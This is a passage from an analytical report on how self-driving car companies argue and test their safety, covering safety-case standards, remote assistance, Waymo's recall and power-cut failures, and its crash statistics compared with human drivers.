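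The board can also limit an approval by excluding difficult conditions such as dense fog, releasing the software to part of the fleet first, capping total mileage, or allowing more of that mileage in some cities than in others. A mileage cap helps when there is little evidence. If a company can rule out only rates above one serious crash per 2 million miles, a limit of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of such crashes at no more than 0.1.

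The recall report gives a rare view of this system at work. In April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. It imposed restrictions again on May 19, the day after the seven cars drove between the cones. The Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The committee acted quickly both times, but the measures that followed the April events did not prevent the events in May.

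### What the technical standards require

Several technical standards describe the work that goes into a safety case. The table draws on *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026). The last column applies each standard to the closed lane.

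| Standard | Subject | What developers must do | A question about the closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Analyze hazards and control them from design to decommissioning | What if a camera fails near the cones? |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm without a fault, caused by limits in perception, decisions or specifications | Find the situations that expose these limits and reduce the risk | What if the camera works but the software misreads the cones? |
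| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Set safety goals for the AI, check its training and test data, and monitor it in use | Did the training data include enough closures at night? |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | The whole automated driving system, mainly at Levels 3 and 4 | Combine the other standards' methods, set risk criteria, test in layers and monitor after launch | How often may a car enter a closed lane? |
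| UL 4600 (2023) | The safety case for an autonomous product | Support claims about the vehicle, infrastructure and company processes with arguments and evidence | Why does all this evidence justify the claim? |

Mudunuri and colleagues consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient by themselves for Levels 3 to 5, and recommend using UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 together to fill the gap. But meeting standards does not settle whether a car is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* notes that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

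The standards can also lead companies to write the safety argument at different stages. Loba and colleagues find that many carmakers write it at the end of development. ISO 26262 can seem to encourage this, although it allows companies to revisit earlier work. A company that writes the argument last tends to build it around the evidence it already has. UL 4600 lends itself to starting with the argument, so that engineers know what evidence they need while they can still change the design.

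### Cars that drive from images and language

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text. In a vision-language-action model, the same network also decides how the car moves. These models can apply general knowledge to unfamiliar scenes, which might help with an improvised road closure. However, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that they may hallucinate objects or misread traffic, and so brake unnecessarily or fail to detect a pedestrian. None of the designs surveyed in *VLM-CASE* (2026) has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

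Models that take spoken or written instructions create a further hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for this hazard in SimLingo, a research system that drives using a camera. The paper lists nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and describes what could happen in each if the system obeyed a dangerous instruction.

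Yu and colleagues also listed the results of obeying safe instructions, which an ordinary hazard analysis leaves out. A car that refused every instruction would never cause harm by obeying one, but it would be useless. They therefore wrote two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. The same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the traffic, so the evidence has to cover combinations of instructions and situations.

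Yu and colleagues' safety case applies only to SimLingo in the CARLA simulator. They leave for future work instructions that are ambiguous or deliberately misleading, as well as conflicting sensor data. The templates help engineers see which tests they need, but they are not evidence that a car would pass those tests.

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the British self-driving company Wayve, address the safety case for an end-to-end network. They divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after launch, and examine each stage under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the closed lane, engineers might ask under "materials" where the training images came from.

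An end-to-end network would also complicate the branch worked out above, because it may never produce a separate output for "this lane is closed". Engineers then can't easily test whether the network recognizes a closure separately from whether it gives the closure priority. If the car drives between the cones, they may not know whether the network failed to recognize the closure or gave it too little weight.

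### Arguing for the conclusion a company wants

A company that has spent years developing a car wants its safety case to succeed. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticized safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Favarò and colleagues summarize the concern that a company may write its safety case after the fact and include only favorable information. A tree of separate claims can make this worse, because each piece of evidence seems to confirm the claim above it. Hawkins adds in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise.

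This happened with Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review, cited by Loba and colleagues, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

Favarò and colleagues accept that Leveson's criticism may apply to Waymo's tables, and added the columns for limitations and counterarguments to reduce that risk. Certified safety experts who had not developed the test methods wrote the safety case, the methods' owners checked it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looked for bias. This is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but all these people answer to the same company. The counterargument column records why Waymo rejected each alternative, so it has no obvious place for an objection that nobody has answered.

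Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires engineers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. They must either refute each one with evidence or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. They must also write side claims, which justify the steps in the reasoning. In the closed-lane example, a side claim would be that recognition, priority and recovery together cover every important way the car could fail. A defeater might be that a car could treat a gap between cones as an open exit.

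The method makes it harder to ignore a known doubt, but engineers can still dismiss one too easily. Chen and colleagues find that Assurance 2.0 has not solved confirmation bias and offers too little help with measuring confidence or managing remaining doubts.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Readers of Waymo's papers can learn what the company measures but cannot check most of the results or targets. Independent assessors can help if they get access to the private evidence. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to see whether they followed the policies. They confirmed that the program met an international standard for assurance cases, ISO 15026-2, and new industry guidance on assessing safety cases.

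That guidance, published by the industry consortium AVSC (2025), covers how to check whether arguments are credible and well supported, and how to find gaps. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a serious process and follows it. But Waymo describes an audit of how it manages and assesses its safety case, not a separate judgment that the cars are safe enough. So the audit could be accurate even though the cars began driving into closed freeway lanes five months later.

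A fuller assessment would examine both the argument and the quality of the evidence for each claim. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, finds that methods for assessing safety cases lag behind methods for writing them. Wagner's approach compares a company's argument with published, reviewed examples, then evaluates the evidence. Wagner has used it on several developers' safety cases during vehicle development, when the developers could still fix the gaps it revealed.

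### Hazards missing from a tidy argument

Even an honest, well-reviewed safety case can omit a hazard. Loba and colleagues give a small example involving automated trucks that must not drive in heavy snow. The basic argument claimed that a truck would correctly measure the conditions around it and recognize when they were outside its operational design domain, but not that it would then respond. Loba and colleagues added the claim that the truck would start a maneuver to reach a minimal risk condition. Such a gap would be much harder to see in a diagram with hundreds of claims.

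Loose wording can hide gaps too. Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* shows that people can interpret the background notes in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram in several ways. A reader who takes "construction zone" to mean any closed lane will be too confident if the engineers who ran the tests meant only planned closures.

Engineers can search for missing hazards more systematically. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, link the safety case to System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method based on Leveson's theory of accidents. Engineers list the commands that control a system and ask how each could be dangerous. A command to change lanes, for example, could be missing when the car needs it, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or stopped too soon. Considering a lane change that shouldn't happen would lead engineers to the case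 in which a car drives between cones to avoid a truck. The method is much better than relying on someone to think of the danger, but it can't guarantee a complete list of hazards.

### Testing the argument after launch

Any safety case will miss some hazards, so UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in service. For the trucks, Loba and colleagues suggest measuring how often the system fails to detect heavy snow and how often maneuvers to reach a minimal risk condition succeed.

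An indicator for the closed lane could be the number of closures the cars wrongly enter. Suppose the claim in the safety case is that they wrongly enter at most one closure in 10,000, and the fleet passes 2,000 closures a week. If the claim is true, the chance of at least one wrong entry in a given week is up to 18 percent, so a single entry would be weak evidence against it. The chance of two or more is less than 2 percent, so two in one week would justify an urgent investigation. The company should count closures rather than cars, since several cars with the same software may make the same mistake at the same set of cones.

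Unlike a crash rate, indicators like this can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. But they work only for claims that somebody wrote down, so a company also needs to investigate surprising events that no indicator covers.

When an indicator crosses its limit, the company has to find out why. Loba and colleagues expect that some violations will require changes to the vehicle or the argument, while others, especially soon after launch, will occur only because the company set the limit badly. Changing a limit can be legitimate, but it is the easiest way to make a failing safety case pass. An assessor should therefore be able to see the original limit, the new one and the reason for the change.

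## Removing the safety driver and relying on remote help

However good its safety case, a company eventually has to send out a first car with nobody ready to take over. Most companies work up to this in stages, and afterward they still keep remote staff to respond to the cars' requests for help.

### The stages and who bears the risk

| Stage | What it can reveal | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
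| Supervised testing | Common driving errors, outdated maps, frequent faults | Safety drivers and other road users |
| Driverless tests without passengers | Whether the car gets out of trouble alone, and how quickly staff can retrieve it if it doesn't | Other road users |
| Driverless rides for employees | Trouble at pick-ups and drop-offs, doors left open, riders who panic | Employees and other road users |
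| Public service | Problems that take many cars, unusual riders or rare events to appear | Riders and other road users |

Other road users bear risk at every stage, and nobody asks for their consent. Employees can in principle refuse a ride, but they may not feel free to, and they may hesitate to criticize their employer's product.

California now requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to offer a commercial service. The rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require 50,000 miles in each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, and the company must also prepare a safety case. The earlier rules did not require this progression, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous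 Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver, but only six had permits to test without one.

The mileage requirement can screen out a company that is plainly not ready, but it can't show that a car is safe. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the car probably crashes less than once every 17,000 miles. A driver who crashed ten times as often as the average American would still have about a 39 percent chance of passing.

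A company may also have to return to an earlier stage. California can now order a company to put test drivers back in its cars, shrink its fleet or shorten its hours. After the state barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the company suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. It then recalled its cars over how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic.

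### What would have happened without the takeover

Supervised miles are weak evidence about driverless safety because safety drivers step in at the moments that matter most. Suppose the software alone would crash at a rate F, and safety drivers prevent a share c of those crashes. The supervised fleet then crashes at the rate

F × (1 − c).

A fleet that has one crash per million miles with safety drivers would have 20 per million without them if the drivers prevent 95 percent of crashes, and 100 if they prevent 99 percent. The supervised crash record would be the same in both cases. A crash-free supervised record is also weaker evidence about driving without them, because the upper confidence bound on the crash rate rises from 3/n to 3/[n(1 − c)], where n is the number of supervised miles and c is the share of crashes the drivers prevent. If c is 95 percent, a million crash-free miles rule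 out only unsupervised rates above about one crash per 17,000 miles.

Developers replay the trip in simulation without the safety driver's steering and braking to estimate what would have happened. If the simulated car hits something, they count it as a collision, even though the real car hit nothing.

These simulated collisions can outnumber the real ones. In 2020 Waymo published a study of 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them with safety drivers. It listed 47 collisions and other contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation. Leaving out the simulations would have cut the total by more than half. But the 29 are estimates, since they depend on how Waymo modeled the way the other people involved would react.

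### California's disengagement counts

California used to require companies to report every year how many miles their test cars had driven and how often a person or the system had switched off the automated driving. People often ranked companies by these disengagement counts.

The rankings were misleading. A company with 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles of downtown traffic may have better software than one with 10 in the same distance on quiet suburban roads. Companies also gave their safety drivers different instructions. A company that told its drivers to wait a little longer before stepping in would have reported fewer disengagements while exposing people to more danger. The counts covered only vehicles on testing permits, so they did not measure how cars performed in commercial service.

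The state dropped the requirement in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report several narrower kinds of event:

- failures of the driving system or vehicle that made a test driver take over
- hard braking by test vehicles, defined as slowing by at least 3 meters per second at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or higher
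- immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a travel lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away
- total miles traveled

These events have clearer definitions, and the state previously learned of many immobilizations only from the news and social media. But the change may also have removed useful information. If a car in working order misreads a row of cones and the safety driver grabs the wheel, the company could argue that no system failed and so not report the takeover, even though it would be strong evidence about whether the car was ready to drive alone.

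### The supervisor in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 miles an hour, the car was then roughly 110 meters away. A driver who took a second and a half to respond and then braked at 7 m/s² would have needed about 57 meters to stop.

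The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of how she had been moving, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to prevent needless hard braking, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime.

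The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. The NTSB also criticized Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

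Complacency can cancel out improvements in the software. Suppose engineers cut F to a tenth, but safety drivers, who now rarely have to act, start missing 20 percent of dangers instead of 2 percent. The supervised crash rate, F × (1 − c), stays the same. The drivers also provide worse evidence, because they no longer notice many of the errors that engineers would want to simulate.

A second crew member, or an alarm that detects when the safety driver looks away from the road, can help keep the driver attentive. But the presence of a safety driver shows only that a company has assigned someone to watch, and that person may not be paying attention.

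### What four companies published before launch

Waymo opened its driverless service around Phoenix to the general public on October 8, 2020. It published its mileage study and a description of its safety methods three weeks later, on October 30. Most of the evidence in these documents came from supervised driving and simulation. The mileage study included only 65,000 driverless miles, about an eighth of the distance the average American driver covers between reported crashes.

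In the spring of 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. By then, its trucks had driven about three million miles under supervision. Aurora announced that it had completed its safety case for the route. It published a *Driverless Safety Report* describing where the trucks would run and how the company managed risks, but did not publish the full safety case.

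Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks, because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said that this observer would not drive and that its system remained fully responsible. By that account, the trucks were still driverless because nobody had the job of taking over, but an outsider would find it hard to tell an observer who never needs to act from a safety driver who might. The episode also shows that a developer's own safety case may not satisfy the company that built the vehicle.

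Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without a monitor. It had published no comparable safety case, and the crash statistics it promoted came from customers supervising their own cars. In a letter to a US senator that March, Tesla described the service as fully autonomous since June 2025, although for the first seven months an employee had been in the car to intervene.

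Uber sold its own self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020 and now works with other developers. On November 24, 2026, Uber began driverless tests of Lucid cars running Nuro's software (Moon, 2026, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*). The cars had been on the road with safety drivers since December 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*). Nuro had also run large-scale simulations and tested the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, with pedestrians and vehicles that ignored the right of way.

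Electrek reported that Uber employees have ridden in these cars since April 2026, but with a safety driver. Nuro's driverless permit covers two counties and speeds up to 45 miles an hour, day or night. Driverless rides for employees come next, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) notes that no fleet size, trip count or distance is available for the new tests.

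In March 2026, Nuro reported 1.7 million autonomous miles with no "at-fault incidents". Nuro has been testing since 2018, so many of those miles probably predate the Lucid car. If safety drivers prevented 95 percent of at-fault incidents, this record is compatible with one every 28,000 driverless miles.

Waymo released the most data of the four companies, though late, and Aurora explained the most before it launched. None of them published enough for an outsider to check the decision to launch.

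### Advice and remote driving

A car with no safety driver may still get remote assistance, which leaves the automated driving system (ADS) in control. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the car from a distance.

Most companies rule out remote driving. When Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, Aurora (2026) told him that its specialists can only give a truck information or advice. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility and Nuro gave similar accounts.

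Tesla is an exception. As a last resort, its remote staff may take direct control of a car that has stopped or is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says in its letter that this lets the company move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets staff prompt a car stopped beside a freeway shoulder to creep forward at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

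Waymo's cars request help from remote agents with tasks ranging from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. They keep driving while they wait if they can, and usually resolve the problem before an agent responds. In one recorded case, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that path.

### How often the cars ask, and who answers

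All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, which is fair if many requests concern dirty seats or need no reply. But Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that changed the car's driving plan, which Markey had asked for and which would be much more informative. The California figure of about 4 assisted stops per 100 rides gives some idea of how often cars get help, but it excludes help that a car receives without stopping for long.

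Staffing numbers limit how much remote help the cars could have received. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Seventy people around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, which takes more than 200,000 hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. Even without breaks, the agents could have helped during at most about 6 percent of that time, or less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. The cars therefore do nearly all their driving unaided. This doesn't show how they would manage if the help stopped, since a few seconds of advice may decide whether a trip can continue.

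Remote help is delayed by latency, the time a signal takes to travel, and by the time the agent needs to look at the scene and answer. Median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds between Waymo's cars and its American centers, and 250 milliseconds for its centers in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes several seconds. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 3 meters in 250 milliseconds and 67 meters in five seconds, so no agent could reliably prevent a collision this way.

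Senator Markey's office criticizes Waymo for the longer delay when agents are overseas and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. When a stationary car is waiting for advice, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters compared with the time the agent takes to answer. The agents' qualifications may matter more. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local driver's licenses, although Waymo trains them in American road rules and has staff in the United States handle emergencies.

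Remote staff can be useful after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, the car braked and stopped by itself. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

### San Francisco's power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars sent requests at once that the agents fell behind.

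Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose far above normal, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars.

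Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose 70 agents each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. They can keep up with 120 requests a minute. If the number rises to 200, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, possibly including repeats from the same cars, and a new request will wait more than four minutes. Such a surge is likely when all the cars run the same software.

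The earlier stages of testing would probably not have revealed this. A safety driver would have driven on through a dark intersection, and a few dozen driverless test cars would not have overwhelmed the agents. Koopman, in comments to Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and not, apparently, a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps in finding the cause, but a driverless service includes both software and operations, and the people in the ambulance depended on both.

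Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The state's new immobilization reports would not cover most of what happened that night, because they exclude cars that eventually drove on by themselves.

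### A wrong answer about a school bus

Prompt remote help can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An oncoming Waymo car with nobody aboard was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which Texas law forbids. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

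The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject an agent's suggested path if it detects a cyclist there. Rejecting bad advice is much harder when the car requests help because it is uncertain what it has detected, since it has little basis for judging the answer. Here the car had already responded correctly, and the agent's answer made its response worse. A safer design would let an agent's answer make the car more cautious but require stronger evidence, such as a second agent's agreement, before the car passes a possible school bus.

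Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American license and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against overseas staff in particular. Agents at any large service will give some wrong answers. If they gave 40,000 answers a week that affected the driving, and 99.9 percent were correct, 40 a week would be wrong.

### When no help comes

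Because agents may be slow, mistaken or out of reach, a driverless car has to remain safe without them. The companies agree on this in their letters. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's trucks, it should carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Nuro's cars come to a safe state if they lose their connection completely, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find somewhere suitable to pull over. California now requires companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how a driverless car would make a controlled stop if the ADS could not reach that condition.

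During the power cut, Waymo's cars could still reach the company's system, but their requests for help sat in a queue, so they waited at the intersections for agents to answer. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block an ambulance, and several stopped cars can trap each other. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) notes that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately.

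A car therefore needs a limit on how long it will wait for remote help. When the time runs out, it should either proceed under cautious rules, such as those for a four-way stop, or leave the travel lane if it can do so safely. The company also needs to stop sending cars into an area before its remote agents fall behind on requests.

After the power cut, Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block streets and cut off the mobile network at once. Companies can rehearse much of this before they expand by flooding their remote agents with simulated requests and by disconnecting test cars from the network at closed-course intersections with the signals off.

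## What driverless service has shown and what earlier evidence missed

When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, most of its published evidence came from supervised driving and simulation. Its cars have since driven enough miles without a human ready to take over to test the conclusions drawn from that evidence. They are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. They have also repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones and past stopped school buses, and neither problem was apparent from the injury figures.

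### Waymo's crash record

On its Safety Impact Data Hub web page, Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The latest update, dated September 24, 2026, runs through June and covers 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had about 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, 95 percent below the human benchmark of 0.21. The count includes crashes that hurt anyone inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault.

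| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury, rear-end collisions | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% |
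| Injury, motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The hub gives percentages and differences for the first three rows, and the counts follow from those.

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those involving human drivers. Usually another vehicle runs into the Waymo car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the road safety institute IIHS, covers Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Among two-vehicle crashes serious enough to report to the police, it counts 13 in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind and 2 in which the Waymo car hit the one in front. There was a hint of this pattern in Waymo's earlier simulations of fatal crashes, where the only crashes its software failed to prevent or make less severe were ones in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

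Waymo's injury crash rate was 90 percent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles. This difference comes mostly from the benchmarks, which were 6.71 and 2.49 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts the vehicles that crashed rather than the crashes, which gives a higher number. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. Waymo's own rate also counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so in this example a benchmark that counted crashes would make its fleet look twice as bad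 as it was.

The next step is to adjust for location, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. Suppose human drivers have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.6. If Waymo's cars do 60 percent of their driving downtown, their benchmark should be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.8.

Waymo corrects the human crash rate for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 percent of all injury crashes, so Waymo divides the rate by 0.68, which would turn 3.8 into about 5.6. It makes this correction only for the broad category of any reported injury, where its reduction would otherwise be about 74 percent instead of 82. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected, so they probably understate how often human drivers have these crashes.

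The choice of area can affect the human benchmark more than the correction for unreported crashes does. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, without adjusting for where Waymo drives or for unreported crashes, and found a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. The hub's figure is five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest presumably reflects the busy streets where Waymo drives. Compared with the lower figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be a reduction of only 47 percent. That comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report. Waymo does better against either benchmark, but the size of the benefit in San Francisco depends heavily on which one is used.

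Waymo still can't adjust the human benchmark for time of day, because the mileage records are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and in Teoh and colleagues' sample, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and makes them look worse than they are.

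### How much three crashes can prove

Three is a small number, but it is far below 58. The upper confidence bound comes from asking how many crashes, λ, a fleet would have to expect over this distance for three or fewer to be a 5 percent fluke:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.05.

Dividing about 7.75 serious crashes by 271.3 million miles gives 0.029 per million miles, less than a seventh of the benchmark. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference.

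How Waymo counts serious crashes is a bigger concern. The company requests a police report only if its own report to NHTSA described an injury as serious or fatal, and it counts the crash only if the police classed an injury as incapacitating or fatal. A crash is therefore left out if Waymo reported its worst injury as moderate, even if the police considered that injury serious. Even if the true number were 9 instead of 3, the reduction would still be about 84 percent.

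The number may also rise as police reports arrive. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Between July and mid-November, The Machine Record lists at least four more crashes in the hub's five areas with injuries described as serious or life-threatening: two in Los Angeles, one in Atlanta and one in Phoenix. In each case another driver was speeding, had lost control or had already hit someone else.

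Waymo's fleet is much larger now, when it has had four such crashes in under five months, than it was when it had three in almost six years. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, so its cars were covering about 50 million miles a quarter. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 16 such crashes over the distance Waymo's cars probably covered in those months. The next updates may show a reduction somewhat smaller than 95 percent.

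### Deaths

News reports and crash records describe three fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars:

- In San Francisco on January 19, 2025, a Tesla traveling at about 98 miles an hour hit several vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo car, according to the law firm Hastings and Hastings. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025, an empty Waymo car slowed to turn right and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist ran into its rear corner and fell into the road, and another car then hit the rider. The sequence comes from Boing Boing (2025) and from Waymo's own report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.
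- In Dallas on August 7, 2026, a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). This crash happened after the hub's cutoff and outside its five areas.

None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo car started the crash, but a fair comparison with human drivers still has to include such crashes.

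In January 2026, Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a simple comparison of Waymo and human drivers for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). By then, Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or about one every 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. By that measure, Waymo was worse than the average driver.

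The calculation mixes two units, deaths and drivers in fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national total rises by one death, but two drivers have been in a fatal crash. Waymo's figure counts the fatal crashes its cars were in, so the human figure should count drivers in fatal crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in four cities were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with 2 for Waymo's cars.

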